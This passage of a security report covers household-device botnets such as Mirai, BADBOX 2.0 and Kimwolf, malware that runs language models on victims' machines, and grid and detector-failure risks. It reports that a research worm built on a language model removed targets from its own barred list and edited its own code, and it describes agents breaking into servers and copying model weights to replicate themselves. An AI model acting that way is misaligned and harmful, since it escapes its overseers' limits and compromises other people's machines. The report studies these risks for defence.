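Operators often make money by renting the devices out. Some customers want a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which thousands of devices send traffic to the same website or network until it can no longer serve real users. Others want residential proxies, which pass a customer's traffic through a stranger's home connection so that it appears to come from that home. According to *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026), people use these proxies to break into accounts, commit advertising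 fraud and copy web pages in bulk for AI projects.

Police or technology companies usually disrupt a botnet by seizing its command servers or the domain names that the devices use to find them. The devices stop receiving orders, but they keep the malicious software and the weakness that let it in, so the same operators or new ones can often take them over again. The section "Finding, updating and disabling models already on devices" covers attempts to clean up infected devices remotely.

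### Mirai

Mirai, which appeared on 1 August 2016, was the first botnet of household devices to become widely known for large attacks. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis, April and colleagues reconstructed its growth by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for infected devices searching for others to infect. They could recognise these devices because Mirai put an unusual number in every packet it sent.

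A device infected with Mirai tried other addresses at random. When one responded, Mirai tried 10 username and password pairs from a list of 62. If a pair worked, Mirai reported this to a server, and a separate program installed Mirai on the new device. This short list was enough because many manufacturers gave every unit of a product the same password.

Mirai infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. In September 2016, the number of infected devices stayed between 200,000 and 300,000. It peaked at 600,000 in late November and had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

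The researchers could identify only 31.5% of the responses they collected, and most of the devices they identified were security cameras, video recorders and home routers. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of the infections. Many of the devices were very weak, and the researchers estimated that most sent less than 250 bytes per second while searching. Yet on 21 September 2016, an attack on the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs reached 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average of earlier attacks on his site.

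A month later, on 21 October, an attack on the company Dyn made Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter hard to reach. Dyn ran part of the system that turns website names into internet addresses. The attack came from about 107,000 addresses. Of these, 71% matched devices that the researchers had seen searching for other devices to infect with Mirai, so other machines may also have been involved. The attackers were probably aiming at Sony's PlayStation network, which used Dyn, and hit the other sites by accident.

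Mirai's author published its code on a hacking forum on 30 September, and the botnet that later attacked Dyn was not the original one. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests that many people were running their own versions. Between late September and the end of February, they recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets. Some operators attacked each other's command servers. Bursztein, one of the researchers, reports in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that another operator admitted taking $10,000 from a Liberian internet provider to attack its competitors.

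Mirai ran only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removed it. But the device's password stayed the same, so another infected device could soon infect it again. Lasting improvements came mostly from network operators. In November, a new version of Mirai attacked a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage customers' routers and knocked 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline. Deutsche Telekom could update the routers automatically and patched them soon afterwards. In Telefónica Colombia's network, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5% between September and February, probably because the company took action.

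### When a worm stops spreading

Mirai was a worm, and whether a worm spreads depends on its reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections that each infected device causes while all the others are vulnerable. If a share v of devices is immune, for example because they have a patch, that share of the attempts fails. Each infected device then causes R(1 − v) new infections, and the outbreak shrinks when this is less than 1:

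R(1 − v) < 1, or v > 1 − 1/R

If each infected device would infect five others when none are immune (R = 5), an outbreak dies out once more than 80% of devices are immune. With 85% immune, each infected device causes an average of 0.75 new infections. A hundred infected devices would infect 75 more, those would infect about 56, and the outbreak would end after infecting about 400 devices in total.

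Patching can therefore stop a worm without reaching every device. In the earlier example of a billion devices, 10% never update and the number of other devices still waiting for the patch halves every 30 days, so the share of immune devices passes 80% after 95 days.

If the number of infected devices doubles every D hours and each stays infected for an average of T hours, then R is roughly 1 + 0.69T/D early in an outbreak. Antonakakis and colleagues give a doubling time of about 75 minutes for Mirai, which matches growth from one device to 64,500 in 20 hours. But 11,000 of those infections came in the first ten minutes, and after that Mirai doubled only about every 8 hours.

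With the slower figure, R would be about 3 if devices stayed infected for a day and about 16 if they did for a week. Stopping Mirai would have required protecting about 67% of the vulnerable devices in the first case and 94% in the second. The durations are guesses, but the results show how much harder a worm is to stop when owners leave infected devices running.

The first 11,000 infections also show why this threshold offers limited protection. Before Mirai began to spread, a single server scanned the internet for about two hours, probably to make a list of vulnerable devices. The infections began forty minutes after the scan ended. An attacker who searches this way doesn't need infected devices to find new ones, so herd immunity doesn't protect the devices that are still vulnerable.

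IPv4, the older but still widely used internet address system, has about 4.3 billion addresses. A server that tried a million a second would get through them all in about 72 minutes. If 200 million of a billion devices were unpatched, a worm with an R of 5 (each infected device would infect five others if all were unpatched) could barely sustain itself, but an attacker with a few servers could still take over every unpatched device that answered.

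Many devices don't answer connection attempts from the internet, because home routers normally block connections that nobody inside the home requested. The newer address system, IPv6, also has far too many addresses for anyone to try them all. Attackers have since found ways around both obstacles.

### BADBOX 2.0

Attackers can infect devices before anyone buys them. The BADBOX 2.0 botnet included television boxes, projectors, tablets, phones and car entertainment systems, according to HUMAN Security's *Unboxing BADBOX 2.0*. Some came with the malware already installed, and others downloaded it when the owner first switched them on. Owners infected still others by installing apps from unofficial stores.

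HUMAN Security, a company that detects online fraud, counted more than a million devices in the botnet. Over a third of those it observed were in Brazil, where cheap Android devices are popular, according to a case study by Claremont Graduate University (2025). Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) puts the total at more than 10 million devices, all running the open-source version of Android without Google's certification or security protections. In July 2025, Google sued the people behind the botnet in a New York court.

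A factory reset often removes malicious software from a phone because it restores the software the phone came with. If a device was infected at the factory, a reset can restore the malicious software too. The owner then needs a clean version, and the company that could supply it may be the one that infected the device.

Cutting off the command servers has had limited success. In December 2024, Germany redirected the traffic of more than 30,000 devices in the original BADBOX botnet away from its operators. Soon afterwards, researchers found a larger botnet of more than 190,000 devices, and then BADBOX 2.0, as SecurityWeek reports. HUMAN Security later counted about 3.5 million internet addresses still contacting domains that defenders had taken from BADBOX 2.0 and the related Vo1d botnets. The number of devices may differ, because a home's address can change and several devices can share one.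 These devices were contacting the defenders instead of criminals, but many probably still had the malicious software.

A manufacturer can misuse its own access to the devices it makes. In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android television boxes. Google concluded that the boxes' Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had built a backdoor into them, sold access to criminals, and then installed the criminals' programs. Google requires makers of Android devices to pass security tests, but Krebs reports that Videostrong got around them by loading the malicious software just after the owner first started the box. Google says it has closed that gap.

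The boxes could therefore receive new software, and the maker used this against their owners. *Google takes down XCPE botnet of 1.3M Android TV boxes* (2026), a summary of Google's findings, explains that a factory reset did not help, because the software reinstalled itself from another part of the box's storage. Google expects the takedown to cut criminals off from at least 10 million more devices they had infected in other ways.

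### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Home routers also turned out to be a weaker barrier than they seemed. The Aisuru botnet appeared in late 2024 and was launching record attacks by mid-2025. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) estimated that it had 1 to 4 million infected machines. In October 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2026), its operators used it to start a second botnet, Kimwolf, which could infect devices behind a home router.

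Kimwolf's operators used a flaw in many residential proxy services to reach other devices on the same home networks as the proxies. A television box that works as a proxy is already inside the home network, so the router does not stop it from contacting other devices there. Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* mentions digital photo frames and web cameras among the targets.

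On 2 January 2026, a small security company called Synthient made the flaw public. Dozens of proxy providers fixed their networks, which helped break Kimwolf into smaller botnets that were easier to defend against. The owners of photo frames did not have to do anything. But other criminals soon copied Kimwolf's methods and competed for the same devices.

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, seizing domain names and servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) states that the four had infected more than 3 million devices and that their operators sold access to other criminals. According to court documents, Aisuru had issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid 90,000, Kimwolf 25,000 and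 Mossad 1,000.

The largest attacks from these botnets reached about 30 terabits per second, nearly 50 times Mirai's attack on Krebs. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* gives a slightly larger record of 31.4 terabits per second. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Canadian police arrested an Ottawa man in May 2026 on charges of running Kimwolf. He faces charges in both Canada and the United States.

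### What happened after the seizures

Cloudflare, which sells protection against DDoS attacks, reported blocking 935 attacks above 1 terabit per second in the first half of 2026, 805 of them between April and June (Cloudflare, 2026).

| Months of 2026 | Attacks above 1 terabit per second |
| --- | --- |
| January to March | 130 |
| April to June | 805 |
| July to September | 251 |

Cloudflare suggests that the action against the four botnets may have caused the fall in the third quarter. The timing makes this doubtful, since the seizures came in March and very large attacks then rose sixfold. Even after the fall, there were nearly twice as many of these attacks as in the first quarter.

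The seizures may still have helped, because attacks might have risen even more without them. Some of the increase may have come from attacks that depend less on infected devices. In early 2026, Cloudflare saw a general shift towards attacks in which criminals send small requests to public servers and forge the victim's address on them, so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. In a separate campaign, Operation PowerOFF, authorities in 21 countries targeted more than 75,000 customers of services that sell attacks and took down 53 domains. Cloudflare thinks this may explain why total attack traffic declined after a peak in April. Because all this happened within a few months, we can't tell from the figures how much any one operation achieved.

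NETSCOUT, another company that sells DDoS protection, also recorded a sharp rise in large attacks. Its *Attacks on Demand* (2026) reports almost 14 times as many attacks above 1 terabit or 1 billion packets per second in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, an increase of 1,286%. The total number of attacks grew much less, from just over 8 million in the second half of 2025 (NETSCOUT, *Unmasking the Swarm*, 2026) to 9.1 million in the next six months.

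In the same six months, Cloudflare counted 23.2 million attacks on networks, excluding attacks that flood websites with page requests. Each company sees only part of the internet and counts in its own way, so changes in one company's figures are more useful than comparisons between the two. Both also have a commercial reason to emphasise how bad attacks are.

Most attacks are far smaller than the record-setting ones. In the third quarter, 98% of attacks on networks stayed below 1 gigabit per second and 96% ended within ten minutes. But Cloudflare notes that even a tenth of a gigabit per second can overwhelm a server.

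New botnets, Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot, have appeared since the seizures. In the third quarter, Cloudflare classified 46.5% of the network attack traffic it blocked as coming from Mirai-type botnets, ten years after Mirai's author published the code. He had been convicted long before, but nobody could recall the copies. Copies of a released open-weight model can't be recalled either.

### How far the comparison with on-device models goes

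The closest parallel is with cheap devices that stay in use after their makers stop supporting them. A talking toy with a language model could sit in a child's room for years after its last update, much as cameras with factory passwords stayed in use. Its owner would have little reason to think about the software, and nobody else would be clearly responsible for it. Mirai also depended heavily on design decisions by a handful of electronics companies, much as many AI products depend on a few base models.

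These botnets exploited passwords, faulty software and dishonest makers, none of which involved a language model. A working password gave Mirai's operators control of the whole camera, whereas a jailbreak or prompt injection gives an attacker only what the model can do, which may be no more than producing bad text. The danger is greater if the model can send messages, read files or operate other apps, as Google and Apple increasingly allow, but the operating system can still limit what the model can access.

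Phones are also harder to take over than cameras and television boxes. Antonakakis and colleagues point out that a few companies with strong security teams control the most important software on phones and computers, while most connected household devices have been neglected. BADBOX 2.0 infected some phones, but the devices Google counted were all uncertified. Google's and Apple's own models run mostly on newer, more expensive phones that receive regular updates.

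The botnets' operators wanted internet connections more than computing power. A television box with no AI makes as good a proxy as one with a language model, so the past success of botnets does not show that criminals will want the models on people's devices. "Malicious programs that run a model on infected machines" covers attackers who do use them.

Problems with models may also be harder to count than botnet infections. Antonakakis and colleagues could measure Mirai because infected devices kept contacting other people's internet addresses. A toy that gives dangerous answers sends no such traffic, so a flaw in its model could affect as many homes as Mirai did without appearing in any company's attack statistics.

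If a cheap toy with a language model has a factory password and stores its model in ordinary files, an attacker who breaks in as Mirai did could replace the model as well as use the toy to send unwanted traffic. Better safety training would not prevent this, because the attacker could install a model that has had none. The maker would have to secure the toy's software and keep it patched for as long as families use the toy.

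## Malicious programs that run a model on infected machines

The criminals who ran Mirai and Kimwolf mostly wanted their victims' internet connections. A malicious program could also use the victim's processor to run a language model. With the model, the program could work out how a computer is set up and write new commands to suit it, without a person directing it.

### What the attacker gains

Malicious programs can already get this kind of help from a hosted model, but they need an account, which the provider can close, and their requests go to a known address, which a company can block on its own network. Fleshman and Lucas (2026) point out in *Living off the Local Model* that when the model runs on the victim's machine, there is no account key to cancel, no provider watching for abuse and no traffic to block. The victim also pays for the hardware and electricity.

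A malicious program can carry its own model, use one already on the infected machine, or send prompts to another infected machine that has one. Researchers have tried all three.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

In the most ambitious of these experiments, a team led from the University of Toronto built a worm around an open-weight model and released it on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines (Guan, Blanchard et al., *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, June 2026).

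An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, such as Mirai's list of 62 passwords. In this worm, the model examined each machine, guessed at a weakness, tried an attack and changed the plan if the attack failed. A control program around the model kept notes, supplied technical guidance and discouraged it from repeating its mistakes. Once the worm had full control of a machine, it installed a copy of itself, which then looked for more targets.

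The network resembled a company's, with servers, workstations and small devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers gave every machine at least one common weakness, such as a default password, a badly configured service or an old, unpatched flaw. They ran 15 seven-day trials, each starting from one infected machine.

On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities in the 33-machine network, took full control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The paper gives the share of the network under full control as 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified.

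Individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded 44% of the time. In most failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code. The copies made up for the failures by trying again. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82% of the time. The real attempts were not independent, because some machines were much harder to take over than others, and the copies failed to take over about 30% of the machines during the week.

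Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. With access to public descriptions of these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This matters for devices that no longer receive updates, because the list of published flaws keeps growing and this kind of worm can use a new flaw without anyone rewriting its code.

A worm that can exploit several flaws also weakens the protection that patching gives to everyone else. Suppose 80% of devices are immune to each of three flaws, and immunity to each flaw is independent of immunity to the others. A worm that exploits only one flaw can infect 20% of devices, while one that exploits all three can infect about 49%, because only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) are immune to all of them. If each infection would cause five more when no devices were immune, the first worm could barely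 sustain itself, but each infection by the second would cause about 2.4 more.

Most machines in the Toronto network were too weak to run the model. Copies of the malicious program on these machines sent their prompts to a machine with a GPU, the type of processor that runs most large models, so even a camera with a tiny processor could take part in an attack.

### What the Toronto experiment left out

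Five of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs, but they had no GPUs in the main trials. Instead, all 15 trials shared a pool of 30 GPUs outside the simulated networks. Each copy of the worm passed its questions back through the copies before it to the first infected machine, which sent them to the pool. Disconnecting that first machine would probably have stopped every copy from planning attacks, so the main trials didn't test the claim that the worm has no single point of failure.

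Guan and colleagues tested full copying separately, on machines with real GPUs. The worm copied itself and set up its own working model in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Copying itself without the model worked in 30 of 32. The worm started these tests with administrator access to each target. If it had first needed to break in, at the 44% success rate of the main trials, about 30% of attempts would have succeeded from start to finish.

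The simulated company also had very poor security, with no antivirus program, active firewall or software to detect attacks on its machines. Every machine could reach every other, whereas many companies divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily get to the rest. Guan and colleagues expect that even a basic division would substantially limit the worm. They also did not design the worm to hide, and it left regular traces that monitoring software could recognise.

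The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. By comparison, Mirai infected 64,500 devices in 20 hours. Five days is long enough for a company's security staff to notice and respond, but households have no such staff.

The researchers have never run the worm outside their laboratory, and they withheld the name of the model and much of the design. There, the worm sometimes edited its own code, and several times it removed an address from a list of machines it was barred from attacking. Controls outside the simulated machines still contained it, but these edits suggest that an off switch built into such a program would be unreliable.

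### Copying a model from server to server

A month earlier, Palisade Research had tested whether an AI agent could break into a server and set up a working model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The agent was given the address of a server running a vulnerable website and had to find the flaw, obtain login details, copy a model's weights and software to the server, and start the model. An attempt counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions.

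| Model controlling the agent | Weights it copied | Successes, excluding refusals | Successes, all attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |

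Opus 4.6 is a hosted model with no access to its own weights, so it copied those of an open-weight model instead. Its 81% success rate therefore measures skill at breaking in and installing a model. That skill improved quickly. Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts.

Leaving out refusals fairly represents what a determined attacker could do with an open-weight model, since retraining can remove its tendency to refuse. The last column better represents the models as released. The samples are small, so the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B could be from about 22% to 47%.

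The websites were easy targets because each had a single, simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as a firewall, a limit on repeated attempts or a system for detecting intruders. Each also left login details for the whole server where the agent could find them, which real websites rarely do. The researchers had told the agent which server to attack, and that server had a GPU powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers on the open internet would probably be the hardest part of a real attack.

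In another demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next target. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers had prepared all the targets.

According to the same paper, renting a GPU that can run the 27-billion-parameter model costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $170 to $340 a week. That is little money for a criminal group, so using the victim's hardware saves a significant amount only when an attack needs hundreds of GPUs. In a small attack, its main advantage is that no company can close the attacker's account.

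### How long a model takes to send

A worm that brings its own model has to send far more data than an ordinary worm. The time in seconds is the file's size in gigabytes, multiplied by 8,000 to convert it to megabits, and divided by the connection's speed in megabits per second. For a 4-gigabyte model at 20 megabits per second, a plausible upload speed for a home, that gives:

4 × 8,000 / 20 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

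| What the worm sends | Size | At 20 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A small malicious program | 100 kilobytes | 0.04 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |
| A model the size of Chrome's | 4 gigabytes | 27 minutes | 32 seconds |
| A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 13.5 gigabytes | 90 minutes | 1 minute 48 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, as Air and colleagues copied it | 119 gigabytes | 13 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

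These times cover only the transfer. In Palisade's experiments, where the machines had fast connections, each complete replication took 30 to 60 minutes.

Slow transfers alone would not stop a worm. If each infected device passed a 4-gigabyte model to one new device every 27 minutes, one infection would become about a million after 20 doublings, or nine hours. With the 13.5-gigabyte model, this would take 30 hours. Mirai needed a fraction of a second to send its program, yet after its first burst its infections doubled about every eight hours. Finding and breaking into new devices would probably slow a worm more than sending the model would.

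The model's size causes other problems for the attacker. Many cameras and routers lack the storage for a 4-gigabyte model and the memory to run it. A 90-minute upload could slow the victim's connection enough for the family to notice. The new copy could instead download the model from a public website, as some of Palisade's agents did, but the website could block the downloads.

None of this applies when the device already holds a usable model.

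### Using a model that is already there

The program described in *Living Off the LLM* (2025) looks for language models on the victim's computer and picks the most capable one. In the demonstration, a small model from Google's Gemma family wrote the attack code, which deleted files from a training dataset. The program worked without an outside AI service, but it needed a computer that already had a language model installed.

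Chrome's built-in model would give attackers many more computers to choose from. Fleshman and Lucas tested what an intruder could do with it after gaining access to a person's laptop. In a simulated theft, the model had to read a password in a photograph, open a locked archive and pick out the file containing a secret key.

The model succeeded in 41 of 50 trials when the researchers gave it a numbered plan and a checklist. In two of the nine failures it took the wrong file, and in the other seven it ran out of steps after misreading the password. It succeeded in 60% of trials when they told it only to recover any login details it could find. Fleshman and Lucas conclude that the model plans badly but follows a plan reliably.

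The model was also fairly good at finding files that contained passwords or keys. In a test set where half the files did, it found 93% of them, but 35% of the files it picked out were false alarms. That share fell to 10% when ordinary files replaced the set's many deliberate decoys. An intruder could use the model to search files on the infected computer and send out only the few worth stealing, which would be harder to detect than copying everything.

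Fleshman and Lucas reported to Google how easily an intruder could get access to the model, and Google decided not to change anything. Chrome's security rules don't cover programs that already run with the user's own permissions, because such programs can do whatever the user can. That is reasonable, since the intruder could read the same files without the model, only more slowly. Companies can switch the model off to deny intruders this help, but they also lose the features that depend on it.

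The experiment used one laptop and did not test whether the model could help a program spread to other machines. Phones isolate apps more strictly than laptops do, so a malicious app would probably find it harder to combine the phone's model with other apps' data.

### Whether a phone-sized model is enough

The successful spreading experiments used much larger models than a phone can run. The Toronto team's model ran on GPUs with at least 80 gigabytes of memory. The smallest model to copy itself in Palisade's tests had 27 billion parameters, which a good laptop can run but which is about seven times the size of the models on most flagship phones.

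Parameter counts exaggerate the gap somewhat. Like Apple's larger on-device model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time, about 3 billion of 35 billion. It copied itself in 4 of 31 attempts, while the previous version, with the same number of parameters, failed in all 25 of its attempts. The new version also took full control of the target in 81% of attempts, up from 36%, so models are getting better at this without getting bigger.

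Researchers have also tested models small enough to include in a malicious program. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) asked seven models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters to write two short programs, one to list the folders on a computer and one to act as a backdoor. When given worked examples and a description of the steps, the largest model produced at least one working program in nearly every set of five tries.

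Success in five tries can hide many failures, because a model that is right only 60% of the time will succeed at least once in five independent tries 99% of the time. An ordinary malicious program can also do both tasks with a few lines of fixed code, but a model can write the code differently each time, which makes it harder for antivirus programs to recognise. Hortea and colleagues consider even these models too demanding for widespread use in malware today.

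A phone may be fast enough for this kind of attack. Suppose attacking one target takes 300 requests, each with a 500-token answer, or 150,000 tokens in total. At the speeds Android Authority measured for the two versions of Gemini Nano 4, generating the answers would take about two hours with the faster version and eight with the slower one. Processing the results of each step would take more time, and the owner might notice a hot phone with a flat battery.

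A phone-sized model in late 2026 could probably help an intruder carry out a plan that someone else had written, but there is no good evidence that it could break into a variety of machines by itself. The weak devices in the Toronto experiment relied on a larger model instead, but one GPU there could handle only about three to six requests at a time. If 10,000 devices in a botnet of a million sent requests at once, the attacker would need roughly 1,700 to 3,300 GPUs, far more than most networks of household devices contain.

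### What attackers were using in November 2026

Outside the laboratory, criminals have mostly used AI in simpler ways. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) discussed this in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors.

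The attackers use AI agents built to test a company's defences, and run them using cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. These agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. The NCSC found that the agents exploited familiar weaknesses and had only tools that a typical attacker has. They are easy to detect for now because they make many attempts, but later versions may be harder to spot.

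The NCSC did not report that any of these models ran on victims' machines, and an attacker can run an open model on a rented server instead. The report is good evidence that criminals want cheap models that a provider can't easily cut off, but it is not evidence of worms like the one in Toronto.

The rise is also recent. When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, officials described a surge in flaws that software companies were finding and fixing. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using such flaws, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

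The NCSC believes that good security practice would prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. This is reassuring for an organisation that can install patches, remove forgotten passwords and watch its network. The owner of a camera or talking toy that no longer receives updates can do little more than change the password, if the device allows it, or disconnect the device from the internet.

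## Whether many weak devices could cause a catastrophe

In this report, a catastrophe is an event that kills thousands of people or does damage that takes a country years to repair. A worm that spreads through cameras or a prompt injection that works on every phone could do a lot of damage without causing a catastrophe. Many weak devices might cause one by disrupting the electricity supply, losing a protection that many people rely on, pooling their computing power, or interacting in harmful ways.

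The cause of the harm also matters, because each cause needs a different remedy. In an accident, something fails without anyone intending it, as with CrowdStrike's faulty file. In misuse, a person directs the devices to do harm. In misaligned behaviour, a model pursues something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Testing an update before release helps prevent accidents but does little to stop deliberate misuse. Arresting the person behind an attack does not change how a misaligned model behaves.

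### A million heaters switched on at once

An electricity grid has to match supply with demand every second. If demand suddenly jumps, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 or 60 hertz. Running too slowly can damage a generator, so safety equipment disconnects it, which makes the shortage worse. Extra demand can also overload a power line. When that line shuts down, its electricity moves to other lines and may overload them too.

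*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated an attacker who takes over internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters and switches them on together. On a small standard grid model, a demand increase of about 30% disconnected all the generators in under ten seconds. Causing that increase would take 90,000 air conditioners using 1 kilowatt each, or 18,000 water heaters using 5 kilowatts each. On a model of the Polish grid at its summer 2008 peak, a 1% increase set off a chain of line failures that cut off 86% of demand.

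*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) argued that these results were too pessimistic because the simulations left out some of a grid's defences. One is load shedding. When the frequency falls too far, automatic switches disconnect some customers, but not hospitals, so that the generators can keep running. Real power lines can also carry more current than their limit for a while, whereas those in the Polish simulation shut down as soon as they exceeded it.

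Huang and colleagues included these defences in a model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) tested a public model of Great Britain's grid, with and without batteries that release power when the frequency drops. The table expresses each rise in demand as a number of 1-kilowatt appliances.

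| Source | Grid | Sudden rise in demand | Appliances needed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soltan and colleagues | Small standard model | about 30% | 90,000 | All generators disconnect |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, summer 2004 | 1% | 180,000 | One line fails, nobody loses power |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, summer 2008 | 1% | 210,000 | 263 lines fail, 86% of demand cut off |
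| Huang and colleagues | North American region | 1% | 820,000 | No protection needed |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region | 10% | 8.2 million | 5% of demand shed, no blackout |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region | 30% | about 24 million | Up to 25% of demand shed, parts of the grid drift apart, no blackout |
| Maksud and Lakshminarayana | Great Britain, no batteries | 2.6% | 1.0 million | 5% of demand shed |
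| Maksud and Lakshminarayana | Great Britain, 500 megawatts of batteries | 3.9% | 1.5 million | 5% of demand shed |

The 2008 Polish result looks like an outlier. Grid operators have to be able to lose any one generator or line without a blackout, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the Polish model did not meet this standard. Texas, for example, kept 2,700 megawatts in reserve, nearly 4% of its peak demand. But the results from Huang and colleagues assume that every operator meets the standard and that all the safety equipment works, and some past blackouts began when a badly configured device failed to act.

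In Britain, about 147,000 home car chargers at 7 kilowatts each would be enough to trigger load shedding if there were no batteries. Many people would lose power, but in the simulation the frequency then recovered. The frequency took nearly two minutes to fall far enough to trigger load shedding, which would give the operator a little time to react. It may fall faster in future, because wind and solar farms lack the heavy spinning machinery that slows the fall.

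An attacker who knows the state of the grid may do better than one who switches devices on at random. Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022), in *MaDIoT 2.0*, confirmed that untargeted attacks mostly fail, but found that well-targeted ones caused blackouts much more often in simulations of smaller grids. Changing how the grid sheds load made those attacks far less successful. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks*, by the BlackIoT researchers, describes ways to run generators so that a sudden rise in demand either overloads no lines or causes overloads that operators can quickly clear.

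All these simulations start after the attacker has gained control of the appliances, which is the hardest part. The appliances have to be powerful, inside one grid, and switched off when the attack begins. Mirai's 600,000 devices were spread around the world, and most of those that researchers identified were cameras, video recorders and routers. At perhaps 10 watts each, they would have used only 6 megawatts even if they had all been in one country, and most of them were already on. If running a model adds 5 watts to a phone's power use, an attacker would need about 205 million phones to match Britain's one million appliances.

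An attacker can do this without a language model, by using the appliance's app or breaking into the servers of the company that controls it. A model would give attackers another method if people let it run their homes. If millions of assistants read the same planted instruction within a few seconds, they might all turn on the heating, though the grid studies did not test this. An accident could have the same effect. For example, a faulty update could make every thermostat of one brand switch on at once, though the maker could reduce that risk by releasing updates in stages.

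Attackers can also cause blackouts more directly, without controlling household devices such as heaters. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by breaking into the control systems of three electricity companies, as Huang and colleagues recount.

### When one flaw defeats a protection everywhere

Phones and computers increasingly use AI models to block scams, malicious programs and unwanted images. If an attacker finds an input that fools one copy of such a model, it will probably fool the other copies too, so everyone who uses the model would lose that protection at once.

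This happened to the antivirus program Cylance, which used a neural network to recognise malicious files. In July 2019, researchers published a simple way to disguise such files. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a security warning from the CERT Coordination Center, reports that the disguise worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, although it worked on only 50% in Cylance's own tests. Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July and by 21 July had released a patch that customers' computers installed automatically. The CERT Coordination Center was not sure that the patch would stop similar disguises. It advised companies to check files in other ways too, for example on their email servers.

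The same technique can defeat several companies' protections. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026), one method of hiding sexual images got past all six moderation services and all nine image-reading models tested. Many of these run on their providers' servers, so the providers could install a fix centrally. Combining several detectors does not always help. *Scam Shield* (2025) argues that combinations of simple scam detectors remain easy to fool because they rely on superficial patterns in the text.

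The harm also grows as more apps share a detector. Guyomard and colleagues fooled Android's nudity detector when only Google Messages used it, and they expected WhatsApp and other apps to adopt it.

A rough calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much harm a failed scam detector might do. Suppose criminals send one scam message a day to each of 100 million phones, the detector normally blocks 95% of them, and one in 10,000 people who see a message loses $2,000.

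| | Messages seen per day | Victims per day | Losses per day | Losses over 160 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector works | 5 million | 500 | $1 million | $160 million |
| Detector fails | 100 million | 10,000 | $20 million | $3.2 billion |

Losses of $3.2 billion would ruin many people's finances but would not be a catastrophe for a country. The estimate is also high, because it assumes nobody reacts for 160 days, the time Apple took to fix its prompt-injection flaw. Phone networks would probably notice 100 million scam messages a day, and banks could stop some of the payments.

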